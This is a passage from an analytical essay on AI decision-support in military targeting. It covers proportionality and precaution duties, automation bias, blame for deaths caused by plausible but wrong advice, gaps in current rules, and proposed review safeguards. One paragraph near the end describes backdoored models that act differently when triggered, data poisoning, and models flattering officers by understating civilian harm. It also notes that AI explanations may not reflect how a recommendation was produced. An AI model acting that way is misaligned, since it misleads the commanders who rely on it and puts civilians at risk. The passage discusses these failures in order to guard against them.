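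Real stakes could make people more or less willing to follow an AI's advice. Wrong answers in the West Point survey harmed nobody, and cadets earned a few bonus points just for completing it. In the Israeli scenarios, refusing a strike avoided harming civilians, so the cautious choice was to reject the AI's advice. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, so the cautious choice was to follow the computer. People may therefore distrust AI when it recommends an attack that could kill civilians but trust it when it warns that their own lives are in danger.

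Participants in the experiments were also free to ignore the advice and had no orders from above. The West Point researchers acknowledge that procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system, and they followed the rules when they fired. Testing each member's attitude to computers could have missed the danger, because much of it came from the training and the rules.

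## What the law asks of the person who approves an attack

The fifth premise of the argument for advisory-only AI is that a person exercises meaningful judgement if they have authority, time, the means to check and the freedom to refuse. We can test this against the law of armed conflict, which sets out what anyone must work out before deciding on an attack. If a commander could meet all four conditions and still skip part of that work, the premise would be false.

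### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the ICRC says parallel rules in customary law apply in both civil wars and wars between states.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives (Article 48). An object counts as one only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A howitzer nearly always qualifies, but a school that used to belong to a naval base does not. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not being used for military purposes.

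Article 57 also requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time.

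Proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, appears in both Article 51 and Article 57. It applies to the harm that remains after the commander has taken precautions. If a smaller shell would destroy the howitzer without killing anyone, a commander cannot justify three deaths from a larger one by citing the howitzer's military value.

Lawyers judge a decision to approve an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This standard allows for honest mistakes, since nobody has to foresee what only an investigation could reveal, but it does not protect a belief that no competent officer would have shared. When an AI advises the commander, much depends on what counts as available. If she could have opened the raw video in thirty seconds, it was arguably available to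 her even if she never looked at it.

Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out, so a machine could one day do it. This dispute matters a great deal for autonomous weapons but less for advisory-only AI, because the person who approves the attack decides on it and therefore bears the duties.

### Three expected deaths and 90 per cent confidence

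In a variation on the earlier case, the howitzer has moved from the wood to beside the farm's barn. The software recommends an attack and displays an expected civilian death toll of three and a confidence level of 90 per cent.

| Question for the commander | Help from the two figures | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a military objective? | A one-in-ten chance that it is not | Whether a feasible check would settle it |
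| How much harm would the attack do? | An average of three deaths | Who is there, injuries, damage |
| Could she reduce the harm? | None | Another weapon, time, place or target |
| How much does the howitzer matter now? | None | What it would do if she spared it |
| Would the harm be excessive? | Part of one side of the comparison | The comparison itself |

She first needs to know whether the 90 per cent is the software's confidence in the label "howitzer" or in its estimate of the deaths. If it is the label, about 90 of every 100 vehicles with this score should be howitzers, provided the scores are accurate in conditions like these. The law sets no percentage at which she may stop checking. Ninety per cent may be enough if the howitzer is firing and no drone is free for a closer look, but it is not enough if an analyst beside her could zoom in and look for a combine harvester's grain pipe.

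The estimate of three deaths is an average, which different situations can produce. Three farm workers may be asleep in the house and almost certain to die. Or the barn may be empty nine nights out of ten and shelter thirty refugees on the tenth, which also averages three deaths. In the barn case, watching for a few minutes might bring the expected deaths close to zero, and the attack could still go ahead nine times out of ten. In the case of the farm workers, watching achieves little, but a smaller shell might save them.

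The average may also be too low. Proportionality covers injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. Some estimation models also ignore secondary explosions, so they could underestimate the harm from striking a howitzer full of shells next to a barn.

Neither figure measures how much the howitzer matters. Destroying the howitzer could save dozens of soldiers if it can hit a crossing that a battalion will use in ten minutes, but would achieve much less if it has run out of shells and the front has moved on. The software ranks it third among fourteen targets, but a ranking doesn't show how much destroying it would achieve.

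Waiting might help too. If the howitzer is about to drive off along an empty road, an attack there might cause only 0.2 expected deaths, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the howitzer would escape first. Allowing for that chance, waiting would reduce the expected deaths from 3 to about 0.1. Whether that is worth the risk of losing the howitzer depends on what it would do next, and therefore on the battalion at the crossing.

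The treaty sets no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Reasonable commanders could disagree about accepting three civilian deaths to protect the battalion, but few would accept them to destroy a howitzer that has no shells and no prospect of getting any.

### When a number replaces the weighing

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that figures like these can displace the assessment they are meant to support. Proportionality requires legal reasoning and ethical deliberation about a particular situation. Armed forces have long turned parts of that assessment into numbers, such as casualty estimates, blast radii and risk tables. AI supplies such numbers faster and for many more targets. A commander who works with them all day may start to ask whether a number is acceptable instead of whether the harm is excessive, and her decisions could then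 be "algorithmically justified" but unlawful.

Dorsey's example of the non-combatant casualty cut-off value does not depend on AI. American forces used to set this value as the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a higher headquarters, but it had disappeared from Pentagon doctrine by 2018. The value determined who could approve an attack, not whether the attack was lawful. With a cut-off of ten, the brigade commander could approve the attack beside the barn on her own authority, but three deaths could still be excessive if the howitzer was out of shells. She might overlook this because three is well below the cut-off.

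The pathologists who moved their estimates towards the AI's figure provide some support for this worry, but they were estimating a quantity. The experiment did not test whether people who see an estimate of deaths stop asking if the deaths are justified, though that is plausible, especially for someone with 96 recommendations to review in a shift.

Defenders of the software can reply that the law requires a forecast, because it refers to *expected* harm, and that a commander with a better forecast is more likely to comply. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations. A program could have a record that a market opens at eight, or that the last attack with the same shell broke windows 300 metres away. Numerical forecasts can also be corrected. If the software forecasts three deaths in each of 100 attacks and investigators later count 600 in total, it has been underestimating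 by half, and commanders should read "three" as "six" until someone fixes it. An officer's feeling that the harm will be low is much harder to correct in this way.

This reply is convincing for estimates of harm, but not for the comparison of harm with military advantage. A program could rate the howitzer's value at 7 out of 10 and recommend every attack that gains at least two points of value per expected death. With three expected deaths, this attack gains about 2.3 points per death, so the program would recommend it. Better data could improve the estimates of value and deaths, but not the two-point threshold, which is a decision about what a civilian life is worth. If a contractor chose that threshold, the contractor decided in advance for every attack how much harm is excessive, and the commander who approves the recommendation may never notice that this judgement was needed.

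### Whether haste excuses a missed precaution

The law requires only what is feasible, and a commander with forty seconds may be unable to open the raw video. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that a party cannot use lack of time as an excuse if its own choice to use AI shortens the time for checking. The briefing accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances but calls it "not infinitely elastic".

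The definition of feasibility does not settle the matter. It refers to all the circumstances at the time and makes no exception for those the attacker created. But the wording of Article 57 supports Human Rights Watch's position. Its duties apply to people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, and it requires constant care throughout military operations. An officer who commits a headquarters to sixty attacks a day with a staff sized for twenty is planning attacks, and at that stage can feasibly add reviewers or attack fewer targets. The plan may therefore breach Article 57 even if a commander who later has only forty seconds to decide does everything she can.

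Taken literally, though, the rule would cover too much. Attackers choose the time of most attacks, and they can have good reasons to hurry. If the brigade hits twenty howitzers at once so that the crews cannot scatter, it creates its own time pressure, but it also gains an advantage that counts among the military circumstances. A more workable version would depend on what the force would have lost by taking longer or attacking less, and whether avoiding that loss justified the added risk to civilians.

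By this test, time pressure is a poor excuse for the Minab attack, because checking the old entry earlier would not have sacrificed surprise. If the hypothetical review office cannot find the errors with five minutes for each recommendation, its superiors would have to explain why they sent it 960 recommendations a day instead of 48.

An article on The Cove shows how a deadline can seem more unavoidable than it is. In its fictional scenario, an ally's software sends an Australian commander a recommendation to attack, with a confidence of 0.94. He has ninety seconds to approve the attack, and his legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise him. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which leaves six seconds per question. Yet the ally's analysts had spent sixteen hours establishing the target's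 pattern of life. The chance to attack may have lasted only ninety seconds, but the legal officer could have started reviewing the evidence much earlier.

### Experience and opaque systems

Human Rights Watch holds that a person needs training, information, time and procedures to judge. The four conditions cover much of this and add the freedom to refuse. But none of them ensures that the person will weigh the attack, so the fifth premise is false as it stands. For example, the brigade commander could have seven minutes, open the raw video, confirm that the vehicle is a howitzer, see that three deaths are fewer than ten, and approve. She would have checked the software's work carefully without asking whether three deaths were excessive.

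In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) try to explain what judging well involves. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, which people acquire more through experience and habit than by learning rules. One of their examples is the old problem of the "naked soldier", in which a soldier catches an enemy bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law permits the soldier to shoot or hold fire, and he may hesitate. A targeting system could correctly classify the bather as a combatant but miss every reason to leave him alone, so only a person's judgement could save him.

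Wood and Rebera think this ability matters even more when a system is opaque, meaning that users cannot trace how it gets from its data to its advice. A commander can still learn when such a system tends to be reliable, much as an animal handler learns to read an animal. She should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. If she knows little about it, she should set tighter limits on its use or leave it switched off.

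They also describe judgement as a limited resource. A novice uses more of it than a veteran on the same decision, and fatigue reduces it further, so they write that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". If a reviewer can think carefully about 30 recommendations in a shift and receives 96, the other 66 may still get five minutes each but very little thought. This also supports some uses of AI. A commander who would otherwise exhaust her judgement on routine sorting could give that work to software and save her judgement for harder decisions.

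Part of this case is weak, because machine-learning systems pick up many patterns that nobody has written down. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can write human sensitivity down as rules, since otherwise developers would probably have built it into the machines. Even if they are right, the lack of rules does not show that software could never notice the bathing soldier.

Experience also teaches people only if they find out when they were wrong. An animal handler usually sees a mistake at once, whereas a commander may never learn whether the burnt-out vehicle was a howitzer. Without feedback, she may mistake confidence for trained intuition. The software may also change just as she gets used to it, and Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers can retrain a model before anyone has fully reviewed the last version. Exercises with known answers could supply some feedback, but they would have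 to include cases in which the software is wrong, and the commander would have to repeat them after major updates.

### Blame for plausible advice

If the vehicle beside the barn turns out to be a combine harvester and its crew dies, the commander's responsibility depends on what she could have known. If she checked what she could and the evidence pointed to a howitzer, she made a reasonable mistake. Under the protocol, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker acts wilfully, so her mistake would not be one. If she ignored a video that clearly showed the grain pipe, she failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Her state may owe compensation even if no court could convict her.

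The same issue arises with a human adviser, since a commander can also reasonably rely on an intelligence officer who is wrong. But investigators can ask the officer what he saw and why he believed it, and his superiors can discipline him if he was careless. With an opaque system, investigators may learn only that it gave the vehicle a score of 90 per cent.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the nearest human will take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was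 too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had designed the misleading controls, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter where the accident began.

A commander who approves AI recommendations in forty seconds each could easily end up in the operators' position, because her name is on the approval and the promise that a human always decides makes her the obvious person to blame. However, military inquiries do not always blame the operator. US Central Command, for example, did not blame the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. An armed force that investigates itself may have reasons to excuse both its soldiers and its equipment, and if it does, nobody is held responsible for the deaths.

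Philosophers have argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, claims that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less they control what it does. The commander did not control its choice either. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it.

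Sparrow grants that human approval avoids the problem for a while, but adds that a version of it remains if people rely crucially on a machine's decisions. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked "friend" or "foe". If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, he made the final decision, but he based it on a classification he had no time to question.

This version is weaker than the original. The pilot chose to fire, and investigators can ask whether he had reason to doubt the icon. If he had none, they can ask who tested the software and who cleared it for use. The rate of errors is often predictable, even if particular errors are not. If the 90 per cent scores are accurate and reviewers cannot check any further, 1,000 approvals at that score will include about 100 wrong targets. Each commander may have acted reasonably in approving her target, but the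 officers who introduced the system on those terms could have expected about that many wrong attacks and can fairly be asked why they accepted them.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also replies to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command can be used to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. A general who had done so would have a strong motive to demand thorough tests. But the person who volunteers may not be the person at fault, and punishing the general could leave a careless tester unpunished.

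The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol as a legal basis for sharing responsibility. These articles require commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by the people under their command. Superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have alerted them to it, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. A general who reads that reviewers approve targets after checking only a person's sex has such information.

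Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a breach. A commander who reasonably believed plausible advice may not have committed one, in which case her superior had nothing to prevent. But a superior who sets the number of attacks, the size of the staff or the minimum score is also planning attacks, so he has his own duties under Article 57. An investigator can ask whether the superior took all feasible precautions, even if the commander made no culpable mistake.

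Responsibility for the deaths beside the barn could therefore fall on different people. It lies mainly with the commander if she had seven minutes and never opened the video. If her headquarters gave her only forty seconds so that it could reach sixty attacks a day, it lies mainly with whoever set that pace. If tests had shown that the software confuses howitzers with harvesters under tarpaulins, and the procurement office withheld the results, the office bears much of the responsibility. A private contractor that hid the results would be harder to hold responsible under Articles 86 and 87, because the company is not normally under the commander's orders.

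People will sometimes die even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He also writes that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. A commander who weighed the attack could tell the harvester crew's families what she believed was beside the barn, what she thought it was about to do, and why she did not wait. If she only approved the recommendation, she could give them no better reason than the software's confidence score of 90 per cent.

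## Rules and working practices that could protect the decision

A superior who sets the pace of attacks could also decide in advance how carefully officers must review them. Hardly any existing rules require this. Most rules on military AI apply to weapons, and governments seldom treat software that only recommends a target as a weapon.

### Where existing rules stop

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes some that find possible targets, alert an operator and rank the targets the operator has selected. Maven does similar work in a headquarters, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the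 directive does not cover such decision support. They blame this gap on the presumption that software preserves human judgement if it only shapes a decision and does not carry it out.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The idea has some merit, because Maven itself sends the firing order once a commander has approved a target. But the limits of such a weapon would be hard to define, because a spreadsheet of coordinates can also be part of the chain. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon an occasion to consider the question by ordering it to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

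The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including tools that only advise. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it commit to training the people who use such systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no limit on the pace of targeting. Human Rights Watch criticises it and similar texts for their "high-level and abstract language". Even such texts are losing support. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of about 80 states signed a list of voluntary recommendations, heise online reports.

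Most governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have sought binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a conference in November 2026, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", and by 3:30 in the morning, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding.

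Even the treaty that the majority wanted would probably not have restricted the advisory AI on the brigade commander's screen. The usual definitions of autonomous weapons, such as the one in the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, cover only weapons that apply force without human intervention, so they exclude AI that only advises.

A separate UN process does cover AI that only advises. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on military AI. The UN record lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports on the three-day meeting that followed in Geneva in June 2026. Participants discussed Maven and software that recommends courses of action, and many warned that faster decisions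 leave less time for informed judgement. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, but agreed only that further talks would be useful. The United States did not attend. In another resolution, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), but no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version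 would cover advisory AI because it refers to decisions, but it requires only that humans be involved, and an officer who approves forty recommendations at ten seconds each would meet that requirement.

| Text | Covers advisory AI | Legally binding | Limits on time or volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | No, but Pentagon policy | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No | None |
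| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not on the usual definitions | Undecided | No text yet |
| UN resolution on military AI (2025) | Yes | No | None |
| US and Chinese statements (2026) | Apparently | No | None |

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The American delegation also justified its vote against the 2025 resolution by warning of "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The argument from existing law is stronger for advisory AI than for autonomous weapons, because a person approves each attack and Article 57 already gives that person duties. But Article 57 requires "everything feasible" without stating how many targets one officer may handle in a shift, so someone still has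 to turn the duty into a procedure.

### A memo and a moratorium

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning, and its lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare. The memo's other three recommendations cover purchasing standards, training, and research into safer systems, including tests in realistic simulations under time pressure.

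A mandatory legal review would settle for the United States whether software that ranks targets needs one. The German concept leaves that question open. Careful review at every stage would be harder to deliver. The hypothetical office with ten reviewers has five minutes for each of its 960 daily recommendations, so examining each target at all six steps would leave 50 seconds per step. The memo sets no minimum time for an examination. Naming an accountable person gives investigators somebody to question, but that person may have had very little control, as in Elish's examples.

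Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have put safeguards in place. One of its conditions for lifting this moratorium is that speed and scale stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". Of these proposals, this one comes closest to protecting the time condition. It sets no numerical limit, but an armed force could find one by testing how many recommendations its reviewers can handle before they start to miss errors.

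### Putting the bus back on the screen

The commander can judge only what she sees, so the easiest improvement is to show her more of what the software discarded. For each proposed target, the screen could show every detection within the area that the explosion might affect, whatever its score. The long vehicle 60 metres from target 5 would then appear on her map, and an analyst could see that it was a bus. She does not need to see the rest of the 388 rejected detections.

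Each recommendation could also describe what is likely to happen without an attack. For the howitzer, the entry might read: "It is expected to leave in twelve minutes. A drone can follow it. The battalion will not reach the crossing before noon." The commander could read this in perhaps twenty seconds and would have a real alternative to weigh. Working out the alternative takes longer, especially if somebody has to find a free drone, but staff can do that while others prepare the strike.

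The evidence for these measures comes mainly from cases in which something was missing, such as the analyst's note about the school in Minab. No experiment described so far tested whether commanders make better decisions when they also see an option not to strike. In a simple test, researchers could give half of a group of officers a target list and the other half the same list with that option added, then compare how often each group approved attacks that a panel had judged excessive.

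The entry could easily become boilerplate. If every recommendation ends with "No attack: target may escape", officers will soon stop reading it. For attacks expected to harm civilians, a staff officer could write the entry, and the commander could ask him to defend it. He would need to know the situation well to do that, which would restore a little of the understanding that staffs used to gain from planning.

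### Minimum minutes and maximum numbers

A minimum review time needs little technology. The approval button could stay inactive for fifteen minutes after a reviewer opens a recommendation, while the refusal button works immediately. If an event requires a decision sooner, an officer could allow a faster review after recording the event. A strike on a howitzer that is shelling a village would qualify for a faster review, but a strike on a warehouse would not.

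Suppose 60 of the office's 960 recommendations concern howitzers that are firing, and each gets five minutes. These take 300 of the 4,800 minutes available, which leaves 4,500 minutes for the others. At fifteen minutes each, the reviewers can handle 300 of those, so the office completes 360 recommendations a day and leaves 600 unfinished. It would need 29 reviewers instead of ten to complete all 960. Under the rule, the force must either make fewer attacks or add reviewers, but the urgent cases are not delayed.

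The evidence that longer reviews improve decisions is mixed. The pathologists who had AI advice were only slightly less accurate with a ten-second countdown than without one. But they had only the image and the AI's estimate to consult, while a targeting officer with fifteen minutes can look for other evidence. At Minab, comparing two satellite images would have revealed the wall. A useful rule would therefore specify which evidence the reviewer has to open as well as how long she has to wait.

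The reviewer also needs a cap on recommendations per shift, because her attention may fade before the shift ends. Exercises with deliberately planted errors could show where to set it. Suppose reviewers find 70% of the planted errors when they handle 30 recommendations in a shift, 65% when they handle 60, and 35% when they handle 96. The cap should then be close to 60. If the force needs more reviews than the cap allows, it has to train more reviewers.

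People under pressure will find ways around such limits. A reviewer can answer emails until the button becomes active. A headquarters can merge twenty buildings into one recommendation to stay below the cap, so the cap should count targets rather than recommendations. It can also label every recommendation urgent to get a faster review. In the example, about 6% of recommendations qualify for one. If that share rose to 60% while the fighting stayed the same, officers would probably be inventing deadlines, and their superiors could see this from the records.

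### A source the software has not processed

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways an AI adviser could fail without appearing to. An enemy could corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. Somebody could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and gives harmful advice only when a specific trigger appears, and research suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures. A model might also learn to tell officers what they want to hear, for example by underestimating civilian harm when a high estimate would complicate the mission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed these failures in experiments, not in military operations.

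A commander who asks an advisory system for its reasons may get a convincing answer even when its recommendation is wrong. A second source that the software has not processed could expose the error, whatever its cause, but only if that source is independent and doesn't, for instance, rely on the same outdated database entry.

It is difficult to keep a second source independent because fusion software is designed to combine as many sources as possible. Unless the force deliberately withholds one source from the software, the "second source" on the commander's screen may already have contributed to the recommendation. Withholding a source leaves the software with somewhat less information, which is a real drawback even without time pressure.

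The check also takes time. If another drone needs four minutes to reach the wood, the commander has only three of the seven minutes left. The rules should specify what happens when no drone is available. They might allow an attack in open country but require a higher commander's approval near a farm. They should also cover what to do when sources disagree, which the American checklists of June 1980 did not.

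Explanations and training take less time during a battle. The earlier experiments suggest that an explanation helps most when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the supposed gun barrel. Cadets with relevant skills were also less likely to follow wrong advice. Keeping readable reasoning traces, as the memo proposes, would help investigators too, provided that the traces reflect what produced the recommendation. Language models' explanations do not always do this. Both measures can become less useful in daily practice if reviewers skip the explanations or training is reduced to a yearly slide presentation.

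Planting errors in the AI's recommendations during exercises is the best way to find out whether these practices work. Instructors know which recommendations are wrong, so they can calculate how much more often reviewers reject wrong recommendations than right ones. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors has about an 8% chance of missing every error in an exercise that contains five, so a bad result may be bad luck. A hundred planted errors spread across a unit would provide a much better measure.

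Airport security services use a similar method during normal work, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An office that approves real attacks could not safely do this, because a planted target that a reviewer missed might reach a battery. Exercises avoid this danger, but reviewers who expect planted errors will look harder than usual. They may also learn which errors the instructors tend to plant, such as combine harvesters labelled as targets, and get better at spotting only those.

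### Making refusal ordinary

A reviewer is free to refuse only if refusing takes no more work than approving and does no more harm to her career. If the form on her screen requires one sentence of reasons for either answer, approving no longer saves her work. At twenty seconds a sentence, writing reasons would take 32 minutes of a shift with 96 recommendations. Her superiors would also have to leave the number of targets she approves out of her appraisal and send disputed refusals to an office outside her chain of command.

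The accounts from Gaza show why this could help, but not how well it would work. Civil aviation offers some encouragement, because its confidential reporting schemes have for decades collected mistakes that pilots might otherwise have kept from their employers. But pilots report incidents after landing, whereas a reviewer who refuses is stopping an action her commander may badly want to take.

Records can also create new pressure. A reviewer who knows that her general reads the list of refusals may refuse less often. If headquarters starts to treat 5% as a healthy refusal rate, reviewers may reject unimportant targets just to reach it. For both reasons, the general should see only figures for the whole unit and leave individual cases to the outside office.

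That office could also audit approvals. Each day it would draw twenty at random and give them to auditors who have an hour for each and do not know the original decision. This would take two and a half eight-hour shifts a day and would not delay any attacks. The auditors could use the logs to see which sources the original reviewer opened and for how long. They should examine some refusals too, because reviewers who can get into trouble only for approving targets may start rejecting good ones.

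Auditors could examine the sample of buildings in the days before a strike, while a commander can still remove a target. An audit after the strike is too late for the people killed, but it can prevent the next mistake if somebody acts on the findings. The sample from Lavender's list showed an error rate of one in ten, and by the officers' account the army treated that result as permission to stop checking. An audit programme therefore needs an error rate, fixed in advance, at which the force must stop using the software or slow down. The audited headquarters also should not control the findings, because Central Command had that control over the report on Minab.

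### An enemy with no such limits

The objection that the enemy will adopt none of these practices applies to some more than others. An officer might reject them all for that reason, even while agreeing that they would improve decisions. Audits, planted errors, records of refusals and training take staff time but do not slow an attack. Showing the bus takes a few seconds. When an incoming missile or a firing howitzer sets the deadline, the faster procedure applies.

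The objection is stronger against the limits on routine targets. If each side had ten reviewers, an enemy without limits could process 960 recommendations a day, while the restrained force could process 360. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the enemy's reviewers reject 40% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Of the 600 extra recommendations, they would approve about 18 wrong ones and 513 right ones. In a long war between equals, 513 extra attacks a day on depots and bridges could matter a great deal.

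The enemy would also need over 500 additional bombs or missiles a day, and most armed forces would run out of these long before they ran out of targets. A force with enough ammunition can hire 19 more reviewers and process all 960 recommendations under the stricter rules. Trained analysts are scarce and take time to prepare, so the force would have to start recruiting and training them before the war. But their salaries would be small compared with the price of the weapons whose use they review. The objection is therefore a better argument for employing more reviewers than for giving each target less time.

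The argument against slower review is even weaker when the enemy isn't forcing quick decisions, as in the opening strikes on Iran and most attacks on suspected militants in Gaza. With slower review, the attackers would have carried out somewhat fewer strikes, but there is little reason to think they would have lost the war as a result.

Two equal opponents who agreed on a minimum review time would struggle to verify each other's compliance. They can count missile silos from satellite images, but they cannot see from outside a headquarters how long an officer looked at a screen. Inspectors would need the logs, but these reveal targets and intelligence sources, and a government could falsify the logs before handing them over. A state that wants such limits can more easily impose them on its own forces, because its auditors can read the logs.
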